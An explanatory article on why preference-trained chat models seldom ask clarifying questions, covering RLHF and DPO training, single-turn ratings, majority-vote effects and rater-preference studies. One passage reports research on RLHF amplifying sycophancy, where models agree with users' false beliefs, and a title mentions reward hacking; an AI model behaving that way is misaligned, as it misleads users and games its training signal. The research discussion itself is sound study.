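# Why preference-trained language models rarely ask clarifying questions

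## Clarifying questions and how preference training works

A clarifying question is one that a language model asks to learn what the user meant before it answers or acts. Chat assistants rarely ask them. When a request could mean two things, an assistant usually picks one meaning and answers that. Companies train these assistants partly on raters' judgments of which reply is better. A leading explanation for the missing questions is that raters judge each reply without seeing what follows it, while a question is useful only after the user has answered it.

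The question "Who is the highest paid football player?" is ambiguous because "football" means soccer in most countries and American football in the United States. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) includes three assistants' replies to it, collected on May 21, 2024. GPT-4 named the soccer players Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, at around €200 million a year each. Claude 3 Sonnet named another soccer player, Kylian Mbappé. Gemini named Joe Burrow, an American football quarterback on $55 million. None of the three asked which sport the user meant. Claude did add "soccer" in brackets and Gemini mentioned the NFL, so a reader who meant the other sport could spot the mistake.

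All three replies are direct answers because each commits to one reading. A hedged answer would have named the best-paid player in each sport. A clarifying question would have been "Do you mean soccer or American football?", and a refusal would have declined to answer. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) sorted replies into similar categories. They counted a reply with up to three questions as a clarification and one with more than three as an interrogation, which they thought no rational user would tolerate.

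Asking is not always the best of these replies. A hedge can cover both sports in one sentence, so it barely inconveniences the football fan. Hedging would not work for another request that Herlihy and colleagues discuss, "Is my outfit appropriate for the event I'm attending tonight?", because there are too many possible outfits and events to cover in a useful reply.

### What counts as a clarifying question

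A request is underspecified when it leaves out something the right response depends on. An ambiguous request, like the football one, has several distinct readings. Herlihy and colleagues define the general idea in terms of probability, calling a request underspecified when its wording leaves the user's goal uncertain. Almost every request would meet this definition, so they also graded gaps as critical if they make a good answer difficult to give and minor if they don't. Using a language model as the grader, they found critical gaps in more than 23% of 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In one request with a critical gap, the user asked for places to park near 72nd Street. The figure depends on one model's judgment of which facts are important, but it suggests that the problem is common.

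A follow-up question differs from a clarifying question because it takes the speaker's meaning as understood and asks for more information. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of both from conversations between people. When a student says she is the leader of her class, like a president or mayor, the teacher clarifies by asking, "Oh, like a head girl?" When someone else says that friends at work are upset about her leaving for a new job, her meaning is clear, and the listener follows up by asking whether she is happy about the new position. Shaikh and colleagues also pass on a test for telling the two apart, which is to put "O.K." in front of the question. "O.K. Are you happy about the new position?" sounds natural, but "O.K. Do you mean soccer?" sounds odd because "O.K." signals an understanding that the question then contradicts.

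Many assistants also end a finished answer with an offer of more help. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Continuation prompt strategy*, complains of "Would you like me to also…" at the end of almost every reply from early 2025 onwards, though this is one person's impression. Such offers can inflate a count of clarifying questions, because they are phrased as questions to the user but come after the model has already settled on a meaning. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), a study of shopping and customer-service agents, uses separate labels for clarifying, confirming, suggesting and closing messages.

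*Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment on how people react to clarifying questions, sets a useful, strict standard for them. Each question had to draw out a preference that the user had not stated and that could change the recommendation. A question is unnecessary if the request was already clear or if no answer would change the reply.

### How preference training works

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across a huge body of text. The pretrained model can continue any document but has no particular tendency to help anyone. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned such a model, GPT-3, into InstructGPT, a sibling of ChatGPT. The details of the method are now outdated, but the paper remains the clearest published account of what raters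 were asked to do.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), about 40 contractors wrote example replies to some 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate those replies. A contractor could in principle have written a clarifying question as a reply.

Contractors then ranked replies to 33,000 further prompts. For each prompt, a contractor saw between four and nine replies, most of them written by the fine-tuned model, and ranked them from best to worst. Each ranking yields a set of pairs, each with a preferred reply and a rejected one. A clarifying question could be ranked only if the model happened to produce one. The contractor then compared it with the other replies as a piece of text, without seeing the user's answer or the better reply that the answer might have made possible.

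The contractors were not the users, either. Ouyang and colleagues told them to infer what the writer of a prompt had intended, and to skip the prompt if the task was very unclear. Skipping removes from the data some of the requests that most obviously call for a clarifying question. Contractors still flagged 7.9% of the prompts in the ranking data and 5.1% of those in the SFT data as ambiguous, although they did not check every prompt for ambiguity.

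OpenAI's published instructions for rating InstructGPT's replies list asking for clarification as helpful behavior when an instruction is "too confusing", and a neighboring line warns against assuming that "football" means American football. These instructions were for the final evaluation of the models, so they do not show what contractors were told while producing the training data. "Too confusing" is also a high threshold, since a question about football can have two meanings without being confusing.

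From the pairs, OpenAI fitted a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt x and a reply y and returns a single number r(x, y). The usual assumption, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, is that the gap between two rewards fixes the chance that a rater prefers one reply to the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, B) − r(x, A)))

The reward model then replaced the contractors during reinforcement learning. The language model received a prompt and wrote one reply, and the episode ended once the reward model had scored it. If the reply was a question, no simulated user answered it. The proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm made high-scoring replies more likely, while a penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its SFT version. This whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

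Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets rid of the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of each winner relative to its loser. The two methods have the same target, which can be written down exactly. If p₀ is the model before preference training and p the ideal result, then

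p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point.

The formula implies that a mild preference among raters can be enough to make a behavior almost disappear. Suppose that before preference training, a model asks a question in 20% of its replies to an ambiguous prompt and answers directly in the rest. Suppose also that raters choose the direct answer over the question 70% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.85. With β at 0.1, the value Zhang and colleagues used in their DPO training, a model trained to the formula's optimum would ask about once in 19,000 replies. With β at 1, it would still ask about once in ten. These numbers are only illustrative because real training stops well short of the optimum.

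Much has changed since 2022. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, reports that many teams now use judgments from other AI models instead of human raters. The data can include conversations with many turns, but raters normally judge only the reply to the final prompt. When they judge every reply, the conversation traditionally continues from the one they chose, so if they reject a clarifying question, the data doesn't show how the conversation would have continued after it. Lambert also notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders therefore know little about what current raters see or are told.

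### OpenAI's statement of 2022

When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT in November, it listed the model's failure to ask clarifying questions among its known limitations. Ideally, the company wrote, the model would ask one when a query was ambiguous, but "our current models usually guess what the user intended." The same announcement includes an exception. In a sample conversation, a user pastes in code that does not work as expected, and ChatGPT begins its reply by saying that it is difficult to tell what is wrong without more information.

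The announcement also says that trainers wrote whole conversations for the SFT stage, playing both the user and the assistant. For the ratings, OpenAI picked one of the model's messages at random from a conversation, generated several alternatives, and had trainers rank them. So the trainers could see the earlier conversation but were comparing single messages. OpenAI blamed the model's wordiness partly on trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, but it didn't explain why the model guesses what users mean instead of asking.

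### How researchers measure asking

The simplest measure is the clarification rate, the share of replies that contain a clarifying question. On its own, it is a poor measure of quality, because a model that asks about everything would score 100%. Researchers who can separate ambiguous requests from clear ones therefore report a rate for each, and the difference between the two rates shows whether the model asks selectively.

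Another approach compares the model with people. Shaikh and colleagues took conversations between humans, had a model write the next message at each of the expert's turns, and checked whether it asked for clarification where the expert had. They scored the match with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If a teacher asks for clarification in 10 turns out of 100, a model that never asks agrees with the teacher 90% of the time, and one that always asks agrees 10% of the time. Both get a kappa of zero, because neither distinguishes the turns where the teacher asked from the others. The weakness of this approach is that the human may not have asked at the right times.

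Many published rates also can't be compared because they use different counting rules. *Generation Space Size* (2025) generated ten replies to each of 871 prompts and counted a prompt if any of the ten contained a clarifying question. The count was 124 prompts (14%) for a small Llama model and 382 (44%) for Qwen3-8B. Under that rule, a model that asks a clarifying question in one reply out of twenty would be expected to score about 40%.

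Another language model usually does the counting, and it can make mistakes. When Shaikh and colleagues had GPT-4 label messages without showing it any examples, it often mixed up clarifying and follow-up questions. Its F1 score for clarification was 0.40. F1 combines false alarms and misses into one measure, with 1 as perfect. With examples in the prompt, the score rose to 0.85.

A stricter test checks whether asking helped. Zhang and colleagues had a language model play the user and answer the question, then checked whether the final answer was what that user wanted. They counted additional turns against the model, and separately measured how often it answered directly when the request was clear and its answer would have been correct. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) similarly instructs its simulated user to know exactly what it meant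 and to judge, yes or no, whether the reply fits. Simulated users are more patient than real ones, who may leave. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), which labels how users respond to an assistant's messages, includes a category for those who never replied.

### The explanation and its rivals

The idea that single-turn ratings cause models to guess instead of asking began as a suggestion. Herlihy and colleagues call it a conjecture, and Zhang and colleagues write that they "speculate" about it. If it is right, models should ask fewer clarifying questions after preference training than before, and training on ratings that account for the later conversation should make them ask more again.

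There are at least four other candidates, and more than one of them may be true:

- The example replies may contain few questions to begin with. ChatGPT's trainers wrote the user's messages as well as the assistant's, so they already knew what the "user" meant and had little reason to ask. In that case models should ask rarely even before anyone rates their replies.
- Models may fail to notice that a request is ambiguous, and a model that sees only one reading has nothing to ask about.
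- Users may really want answers, because a question costs them time and effort. Raters who prefer a direct answer would then be judging correctly, and would go on preferring it after seeing the whole conversation.
- Developers may tell their models, or the people who rate them, to attempt an answer first, in which case the guessing is a product decision that a changed instruction could reverse.

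## Why rating a single reply undervalues a question

Herlihy and colleagues arrived at the single-turn explanation while studying chatbots that recommend things such as films and gifts. They consider a user who wants something specific, say a short comedy for the whole family, but types only part of it, leaving the chatbot to work out the rest. They model this as a partially observed decision process, in which an agent makes a series of choices without seeing everything that the outcome depends on. In such a process, an action can be worth taking purely for the information it brings. A clarifying question, for example, recommends nothing but can improve the next reply.

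### The two objectives

Herlihy and colleagues write down what a chatbot should maximize and what RLHF maximizes in practice. In slightly simplified notation, the ideal chatbot maximizes

E U(θ, q, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …), with θ and q drawn from real users

Here θ is the user's goal and q is the opening message. The chatbot's first reply is a₁, the user's response to it is o₁, and so on until the user leaves. The utility U measures how well the whole conversation served the goal, and E is the average over users, messages and replies. The chatbot's policy, its rule for choosing a reply given the conversation so far, determines every a. If a₁ is a question, it is credited whenever the user's response makes a₂ better.

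RLHF approximately maximizes

E U(θ, q, a), with θ and q drawn from the raters' work

This formula includes only one reply and no user response, so a question gets no credit for anything that happens later. The goals θ are also now the raters' guess at what the user wanted, because raters see only the message. Herlihy and colleagues treat the short-sightedness and the use of raters who are not the users as separate faults.

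### Short-sightedness

In reinforcement learning, a discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much an action's later rewards count, and at 0 only the immediate reward matters. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that the developers of ChatGPT and similar systems in effect set it to 0, although people use these systems for multi-turn conversations. They call this "an unexplained decision." Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, argue that training a model to produce highly rated single replies discourages it from asking questions or hedging. They propose training on assistance games instead, in which a person and an assistant share a reward that depends on a goal only the person knows.

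However, Knox and colleagues also show that training on single replies can still account for later turns. If raters judged a reply by how much it worsens the best outcome still available, a good question would score well because it leads to a good outcome. A model that picked the highest-rated reply each time would then also do best over the whole conversation. The training code would be the same, and only the meaning of the scores would differ. Knox and colleagues cite earlier work in which this account of human judgment fitted a set of human preferences better than the usual one, though their own experiments use small grid worlds and simulated preferences.

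So the short-sightedness may come more from the raters than from the algorithm. To give a question its full value, a rater has to imagine the user's answer and the reply that would follow. Herlihy and colleagues suspect that raters don't do this and find an attempted answer more helpful than a question, even when the attempt is wrong or wordy. Testing this requires measuring what raters reward.

### Raters who are not the users

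Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) model the raters' guess in more detail in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. In the model, a user with some intent writes a prompt, and a rater infers an intent from the prompt and uses it to judge the replies. The best reply to a medical question, for example, may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor. They prove that the error in a learned preference is at most the sum of two parts, one from misjudging replies in a known context and one from inferring the wrong context. They also cite studies in which human raters agreed on only about 65% of pairs, and attribute much of this disagreement to missing context.

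Herlihy and colleagues add that raters may like long replies that cover every possibility, even though users have to read them. Raters may also give the feedback they think their employer expects. And the training prompts may include too many clear requests, for which a clarifying question would be useless.

Unlike rating one reply at a time, a mismatch between raters and users doesn't always make a model ask fewer questions. A rater who sees only one reading of a prompt will find a question pointless, but one who notices more readings than the user had in mind could reward a question that the user would find annoying. Rating whole conversations wouldn't remove the mismatch if raters still had to guess the user's goal.

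### What Herlihy and colleagues tested

Their experiments used GPT-4, a 2023 model long since superseded, so the results are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 also produced the labels behind their estimate that more than 23% of 600 OpenAssistant requests were severely underspecified. When they tested its labeling on 1,200 synthetic requests with known labels, it caught only 14% of the severe cases and wrongly flagged about 2% of the others. At those rates, it could not have flagged 23% of the OpenAssistant requests even if all of them had been severe. It must have behaved differently on real requests, so the check is little help in judging whether 23% is too high or too low.

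The researchers built the synthetic requests from templates. A request for a film, for instance, had four requirements (genre, release date, audience and running time), and they deleted some of them. A request counted as severely underspecified if at most one requirement was left. GPT-4 then replied to both the synthetic and the real requests without special instructions. Direct answers were by far the most common type of reply at every level of underspecification, although hedges and questions became more common as more information was missing.

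In another test, the researchers told GPT-4 to begin by asking about up to three missing factors. A language model played the user and revealed a requirement only when asked about it. Each recommended film was scored by the share of the user's four requirements it met. Conversations that opened with a question scored nothing at first but did much better by the second step, especially when the request was severely underspecified. The test favored asking, though, because each conversation ended as soon as GPT-4 recommended something, so a user who got the wrong kind of film couldn't object.

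The wording of the instructions also mattered. Telling GPT-4 to ask itself whether it had enough information hardly changed its behavior. When it was told to ask about important missing factors and otherwise answer directly, it asked many questions about severely underspecified requests, often more than three, and mostly answered directly when nothing was missing. Its recommendations improved for incomplete requests and stayed about as good for complete ones.

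GPT-4 could therefore recognize many incomplete requests and ask about them, at least in these simple templates, but by default it rarely did. This counts against the idea that it failed to notice missing information. The single-turn explanation fits this behavior, but a developer's decision to favor immediate answers fits it equally well. Herlihy and colleagues did not compare GPT-4 before and after preference training, so their results can't show that the ratings caused the guessing.

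### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the argument works and how large the effect could be. Suppose 60% of the people who send a request mean A and 40% mean B. An answer is worth 1 if it matches what the user meant and 0 if it doesn't. Raters who see a clarifying question without the rest of the conversation give it 0.3, but a question followed by the right answer is worth 0.9, after subtracting 0.1 for the extra turn.

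| | User means A (60%) | User means B (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Question, rated alone | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Question, then the right answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Suppose also that each rater has one meaning in mind and compares answer A with the question alone. Raters who mean A choose the answer and raters who mean B choose the question, so the votes go 60 to 40 for answering. By the usual preference formula, the answer's reward is higher than the question's by ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

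With only two possible replies, the formula for ideal training in Rafailov and colleagues becomes

new odds of asking = old odds of asking × (40/60)^(1/β)

At β = 0.1, which lets the model move far from its starting point, training multiplies the model's original odds of asking by the vote odds raised to the tenth power, and (2/3)¹⁰ is about 0.017. A model that asked 5% of the time before training would then ask about 0.09% of the time, or once in 1,100 replies. At β = 1, it would still ask 3.4% of the time.

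The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the vote shares exactly, that training reaches its optimum, and that the model can't hedge or answer B. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, make similar simplifying assumptions to explain why preference training can make models agree more with users' false beliefs. They also tested their prediction on real reward models. For each prompt, they scored 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies increased agreement on prompts where the reward favored it and reduced agreement on the others. They didn't study clarifying questions, but their result supports the inference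 that a gap in reward leads to a change in behavior.

Their analysis also shows how the prediction can fail. The exponential gives great weight to the few replies with the highest rewards, so the average reward of a type of reply doesn't determine whether it becomes more common. Suppose that one in twenty of the model's questions is apt and earns a reward 0.41 higher than the answer's, while the rest earn 0.41 less than the answer. Questions still earn less on average, but at β = 0.1 the formula raises the rate of asking from 5% to about 13%, and nearly all the questions the model then asks are apt. Raters who dislike most questions but love a few good ones could therefore teach a model to ask more often and more selectively.

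Repeated training amplifies a small preference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if developers train in k rounds, each time penalizing drift only from the previous round's model, the ideal result matches that of one round with the penalty weight β divided by k. In the example, ten rounds at β = 1 would reduce asking from 5% to 0.09%, as would one round at β = 0.1. This assumes the rewards stay the same throughout. Developers who collect new ratings between rounds could correct the trend.

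### Why majority votes can hide the gain

Short-sightedness is only part of the problem. Even if raters saw how each conversation ended, their votes would record which conversation they preferred but not by how much. Over whole conversations, asking averages 0.9 and answering A averages 0.6. But the 60% of users who mean A get 1 from an immediate answer and 0.9 if the model asks first, so they prefer the answer. The other 40% lose 0.9 when the model doesn't ask, but their votes count the same as anyone else's. The votes therefore stay at 60 to 40, and training reduces asking exactly as much as before.

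*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes this problem in general. The paper uses "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's judgment but is missing from the training data, and what the user meant is a clear case. In its hypothetical example, a college admissions chatbot learns from its users' votes. Most users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. This slightly improves its replies for most users but badly hurts the students who need the money.

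They prove that standard preference learning ranks replies by how often they win against the alternatives, a voting rule called the Borda count. They also prove that no method can always rank replies correctly by average benefit using only such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Fitting a model to numerical ratings would recover that ranking if people's numbers reflect how much they gain or lose. In the example, such ratings of whole conversations would give 0.9 for asking and 0.6 for answering.

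The problem is less severe if people judge small differences inconsistently. Users who mean A lose only 0.1 from a question, so some of them may vote for it. If everyone who means B votes for the question, it wins a majority when users who mean A choose the direct answer less than five-sixths of the time. The problem is also less severe if a request has five equally likely meanings, because any single guess is wrong for 80% of users, who would all vote for the question. Majority voting does the most harm when one reading is clearly the most common but far from certain.

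It also matters whether raters settle on one meaning. A rater who weighs both possibilities would compare 0.6 for answer A with 0.3 for the question alone and choose the answer. If that rater saw the rest of the conversation, or imagined it as Knox and colleagues suggest, the comparison would be 0.6 against 0.9 and the rater would choose the question. Labels based on how conversations end should therefore be enough for such raters, whose only problem is that they don't consider what follows the reply. If raters instead vote as one particular user, the labels would also need to record the size of the benefit.

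### When a wrong guess is cheap to correct

So far the example has treated a wrong guess as final. In a chat, the user can reply "No, I meant B" and get another answer. If this costs the user d, then a user who means B ends up with 1 − d after a wrong guess, and answering A averages

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (1 − d) = 1 − 0.4d

Asking still averages 0.9, so it is better only when d is greater than 0.25, meaning that a correction is more than two and a half times as much trouble as answering a question. If the two were equally troublesome, guessing would do better, averaging 0.96, because every user has to answer a question but only those the model misunderstood have to correct it. More generally, a model should ask when the chance of a wrong guess times the trouble of correcting it exceeds the trouble of answering the question. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for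 clarification, credits Zhang and Choi with a similar principle, that a question is useful only when its expected benefit outweighs the burden of another exchange.

Search engine researchers have studied the same trade-off. *Towards Building Economic Models of Conversational Search* (Azzopardi, Aliannejadi and Kanoulas, 2022) compares a system that asks before showing results with one that shows results and then takes feedback. In its model of asking first, more questions are worth asking when new searches take a lot of effort or results take a long time to check, and fewer when the questions are hard to answer or the original query was already good. This work is purely theoretical. *Analysing Mixed Initiatives and Search Strategies during Conversational Search* (2021) took its estimates of user effort from a user study and then varied them. Once searching again took little enough effort,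 clarifying first was better only for users who looked at fewer than two results per query. For everyone else, a series of queries worked better, even if some of them were poor.

An assistant trained for the whole interaction may also act first and learn from corrections. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one to help a person build houses in the video game Minecraft without showing it the plans. In one case it built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the others. This shows that training on a hidden shared goal can produce useful guesses, but not that guessing was better than asking, because the assistant could not ask questions in words.

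Fixing a misunderstanding later in a chat may be harder than it looks. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, a 2025 study of 15 models, simulated users who revealed their requirements over several turns. Performance on six kinds of task was on average 39% lower than when the models got all the information at once. The models made early assumptions, relied on them too heavily and did not recover. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) challenges this reading and defends tentative early answers as "not simply erroneous." The simulated users were passive and never pointed out a wrong assumption, so the 39% drop may show what happens when nobody corrects the model rather than how hard a correction is. In other research reviewed in *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), models could often fix an error once someone showed them where it was, but their performance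 could also fall when users changed their requests partway through.

Users also have to notice the mistake. Suppose a correction lowers the value of the conversation by only 0.1, but one in five users who get a wrong answer doesn't notice and gets no value. Guessing then averages about 0.89, slightly worse than asking. A direct answer therefore works better when it makes its assumption obvious, for example by naming the sport when someone asks about football.

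The value of 0.9 for asking also assumes that the model asks a good question at the right time. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model had to identify which object a speaker meant, with a penalty for unnecessary questions. Before training on the task, it asked a question in 52% of the cases that didn't need one and in only 26% of the cases that did. Its questions did not improve its accuracy, and it earned an average reward of 0.486, compared with 0.584 for never asking. Ratings that favored all questions would not have fixed this, because the model was asking in the wrong cases.

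The case for guessing is weakest when the model's reply does something that is hard to undo. An assistant that emails the wrong client or deletes the wrong folder can't fix the mistake with a second message. In the example, a model that was 90% sure of the user's meaning would be right to guess as long as a wrong guess did no more harm than a right answer did good. Wrongly deleting a folder that has no backup could do many times that much harm, and the model would then be right to ask even if it were 99% sure.

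## What human and AI raters reward

If single-turn ratings teach models not to ask, raters must prefer direct answers to clarifying questions. Researchers can check this in several large public collections of ratings. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the collection that best fits this explanation, raters preferred direct advice only slightly more than half the time. Results in other collections are mixed, and the quality of the questions seems to matter.

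### What raters see and are told

OpenAI's instructions for evaluating InstructGPT treated asking for clarification as helpful when an instruction was too confusing. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes more recent rater guidelines that go further, released with more than 40,000 comparisons that the chipmaker Nvidia paid for. For each comparison, three to five people independently read a real user's prompt and two models' replies, then marked which reply was better and by how much.

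Many of the prompts were conversations with several turns, but the raters judged only the last reply. The guidelines allowed them to assume that the conversation might continue, with the example that sometimes "the best assistant response would be asking a clarifying question." When a prompt was ambiguous, raters were generally supposed to prefer the reply that addressed the ambiguity. This resembles Knox and colleagues' description of raters who judge a reply by the outcomes it leaves open. The guidelines also show that developers don't always tell raters to reward an immediate attempt.

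Other parts of the guidelines favor direct answers. A reply gets full marks for correctness only if it completes the task, and the lowest mark if it doesn't attempt the task "for no good reason." The rater has to decide whether an ambiguity is a good enough reason. Raters can fault a reply for ignoring an ambiguity only if this makes the reply confusing or misleading, not if the reply follows a natural reading of the prompt.

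Which answer seems natural depends on the rater. About 57% of the raters for general prompts were in the United States and 17% in Britain. If a user asks who the highest-paid football player is, an American rater might find an answer about Joe Burrow natural, and a British rater might find one about Cristiano Ronaldo natural, so neither would have a reason to want a clarifying question.

Such a pair might not reach the training data. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed best and dropped the pair if those three were still far apart. This removes careless ratings, but it can also remove pairs on which raters disagreed because they understood the prompt differently. Raters also skipped requests for medical, legal or financial advice, where a missing detail can change the right answer.

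The way Wang and colleagues at Nvidia built the longer conversations may have made questions look worse to raters than they were. To avoid using text from ChatGPT, they replaced the assistant's earlier messages with new ones from other models, but kept the user's messages. If a new message asked a question, the user's next message would usually not answer it, because it had been written in reply to the original message. The team read about a hundred of these conversations and found few that seemed unnatural, so the effect is probably small.

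### What raters chose in HH-RLHF

Guidelines show only what raters were supposed to do. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to find out what they actually preferred without deciding in advance what to look for. It has three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one list from the other gives the difference between the two replies in a pair. A sparse autoencoder, a neural network that describes complicated data with a few active features at a time, then learns 32 features that capture these differences. On average, about four of them are active for any one pair.
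2. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it. A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the results don't match.
3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of winning when the difference in length is held constant.

For the HH-RLHF dataset, released in 2022, crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies. Movva and colleagues found that in 24% of pairs, the replies differed in whether they gave direct advice or content instead of asking clarifying questions. In those pairs, the direct reply won about 53.5% of the time, 7 percentage points more often than the other. Raters objected more strongly when a reply expressed uncertainty or deflected instead of answering directly. Doing so lowered its win rate by 14 points.

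A lean of 53.5 to 46.5 is much smaller than the 60 to 40 in the invented example above, but preference training can amplify it. At β = 0.1, the formula for ideal training multiplies the odds of asking by (46.5/53.5)¹⁰, or about 0.25. A model that asked 5% of the time before training would then ask about 1.3% of the time. This calculation assumes the lean is the same for every prompt, which is unlikely. A good reward model would learn that questions do better after some prompts than others.

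The 7 points also exclude any penalty for being short, because length was held constant. That helps isolate the effect of asking, but in practice a clarifying question is usually shorter than an answer, and raters in many datasets prefer longer replies.

These are correlations, so raters may have disliked something other than the questions in these replies. Movva and colleagues point out, however, that a model can learn from a feature that merely accompanies the winning replies. Training could therefore discourage questions even if the replies containing them lost for other reasons.

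A bigger problem is that the method uses the replies without the prompts. Movva and colleagues found that adding the prompts didn't improve their predictions of which reply would win. But without the prompt, we can't tell whether a question was necessary. The 7 points are an average over ambiguous requests, where a question might have been the best reply, and clear ones, where the raters were right to reject it.

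Many of the questions may have been bad. Wang and colleagues describe HH-RLHF as low-quality data by 2025 standards, with replies from relatively weak models and limited checks on the raters' work. Several other features suggest that the raters could tell good questions from bad ones. Avoiding generic "tell me more" questions raised the win rate by 4 points. Giving specific, useful details, including targeted clarifying questions and concrete suggestions, raised it by 6 points, although this feature was active in only 5% of pairs. Asking for clarification when the user's question was unclear made no difference.

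Training on such votes could therefore make a model more selective about asking questions, rather than stop it from asking them, if the model produces some good questions during training and the reward model scores them highly.

The feature descriptions should also be read with caution. Another HH-RLHF feature, asking for clarification *instead of* giving substantive advice, raised the win rate by 3 points. Read literally, this is almost the opposite of the main result. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that a short description can't fully capture a feature and recommend reading the underlying pairs. Their list also misses much of what the HH-RLHF raters responded to. The features achieved only 30% of a trained reward model's improvement over random guessing, against 93% for votes from the website Chatbot Arena.

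### Other datasets point both ways

Movva and colleagues applied the same method to six other datasets, and four of them had features related to asking:

| Dataset | What the reply does | Change in win rate | Share of pairs | Raters favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 points | 24% | Answering |
| Reddit | Gives concise, direct advice without asking for clarification or elaborating | +31 points | 19% | Answering |
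| Reddit | Asks no follow-up questions | −9 points | 11% | Asking |
| PRISM | Asks a follow-up question to clarify or elaborate | −5 points | 27% | Answering |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers immediately without clarifying questions | −3 points | 25% | Asking, slightly |
| Tulu 3 | Asks for clarification when information is missing or unclear | +4 points | 11% | Asking |

The 31 points for Reddit, seemingly the strongest evidence against asking, come from a feature that a comment can have by being concise and direct, as well as by not asking for clarification. The researchers also kept only pairs in which the winning comment had at least twice as many upvotes as the other. Selecting such clear wins probably makes the effects look larger. The other Reddit feature favors comments that ask follow-up questions.

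Reddit's voters also differ from a chatbot's user. Most of them are reading someone else's question, so a comment that asks the original poster for more details gives them nothing useful. A direct answer might help anyone with a similar problem. Upvotes are therefore a poor guide to what the poster would have wanted.

PRISM is more informative here. Its participants started their own conversations about values and controversial subjects, and ranked replies from four models at each turn. The raters were the users, so misunderstanding what the user meant can't explain why they marked down follow-up questions. They may not have considered how the conversation would continue after the question, or they may just have wanted an answer. The follow-up question category also includes both clarifying questions and questions that invite the user to elaborate, and someone who asked for a view on abortion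 may well find the second kind evasive.

At Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two chatbots' replies to their own prompts. Their small preference for clarifying questions may be noise, since only 7 of the 22 features had a statistically significant effect on the votes. Another feature, which covers clarifying questions along with other behavior, had the opposite effect, −6 points. Other features mattered far more to voters. For example, headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate by 19 points, and refusals lowered it by 31.

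Movva and colleagues also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, from all the datasets. Their results therefore provide little evidence about programming requests that leave out an important requirement, where users may be more willing to answer a question.

The two remaining datasets, Community Alignment and PKU-SafeRLHF, had no feature for clarifying questions. PKU-SafeRLHF is a safety dataset, and its main features concern harmful requests. For Community Alignment, a single model was told to write four replies to each prompt that expressed different values. The replies differed in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options, but had a fairly consistent style. If none of the replies asks a question, raters can't vote for or against asking.

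A model trained on such data could still become less likely to ask clarifying questions. In Community Alignment, replies that answered directly with practical suggestions had a win rate 36 points higher than replies that turned the prompt into an ethical or philosophical discussion. A reward model might learn from this to penalize anything other than immediate suggestions, including clarifying questions, even if its training data contains no ratings of such questions.

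Movva and colleagues describe a similar risk with advice about environmental sustainability, which lowered a response's win rate by 34 points in the same dataset. Raters rejected the advice mostly because it was irrelevant, not because they were especially hostile to environmental concerns. For example, someone who asked what to wear to a formal event got a lecture on sustainable fashion. A reward model could learn to penalize such advice even where it is relevant. Similarly, if raters reject pointless clarifying questions, the model could learn to penalize useful ones.

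### Questions at the end of a reply

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) started with a list of 40 traits, such as being verbose or polite, and had the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash mark which reply in each pair showed more of each trait. They then compared these labels with the raters' votes.

A trait's strength is the share of all pairs of replies in which the reply with more of that trait won, minus the share in which it lost. In 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, collected between June and August 2024, verbosity had a strength of 0.16. Ending with a follow-up question had a strength of −0.03, which made it one of the five most discouraged traits.

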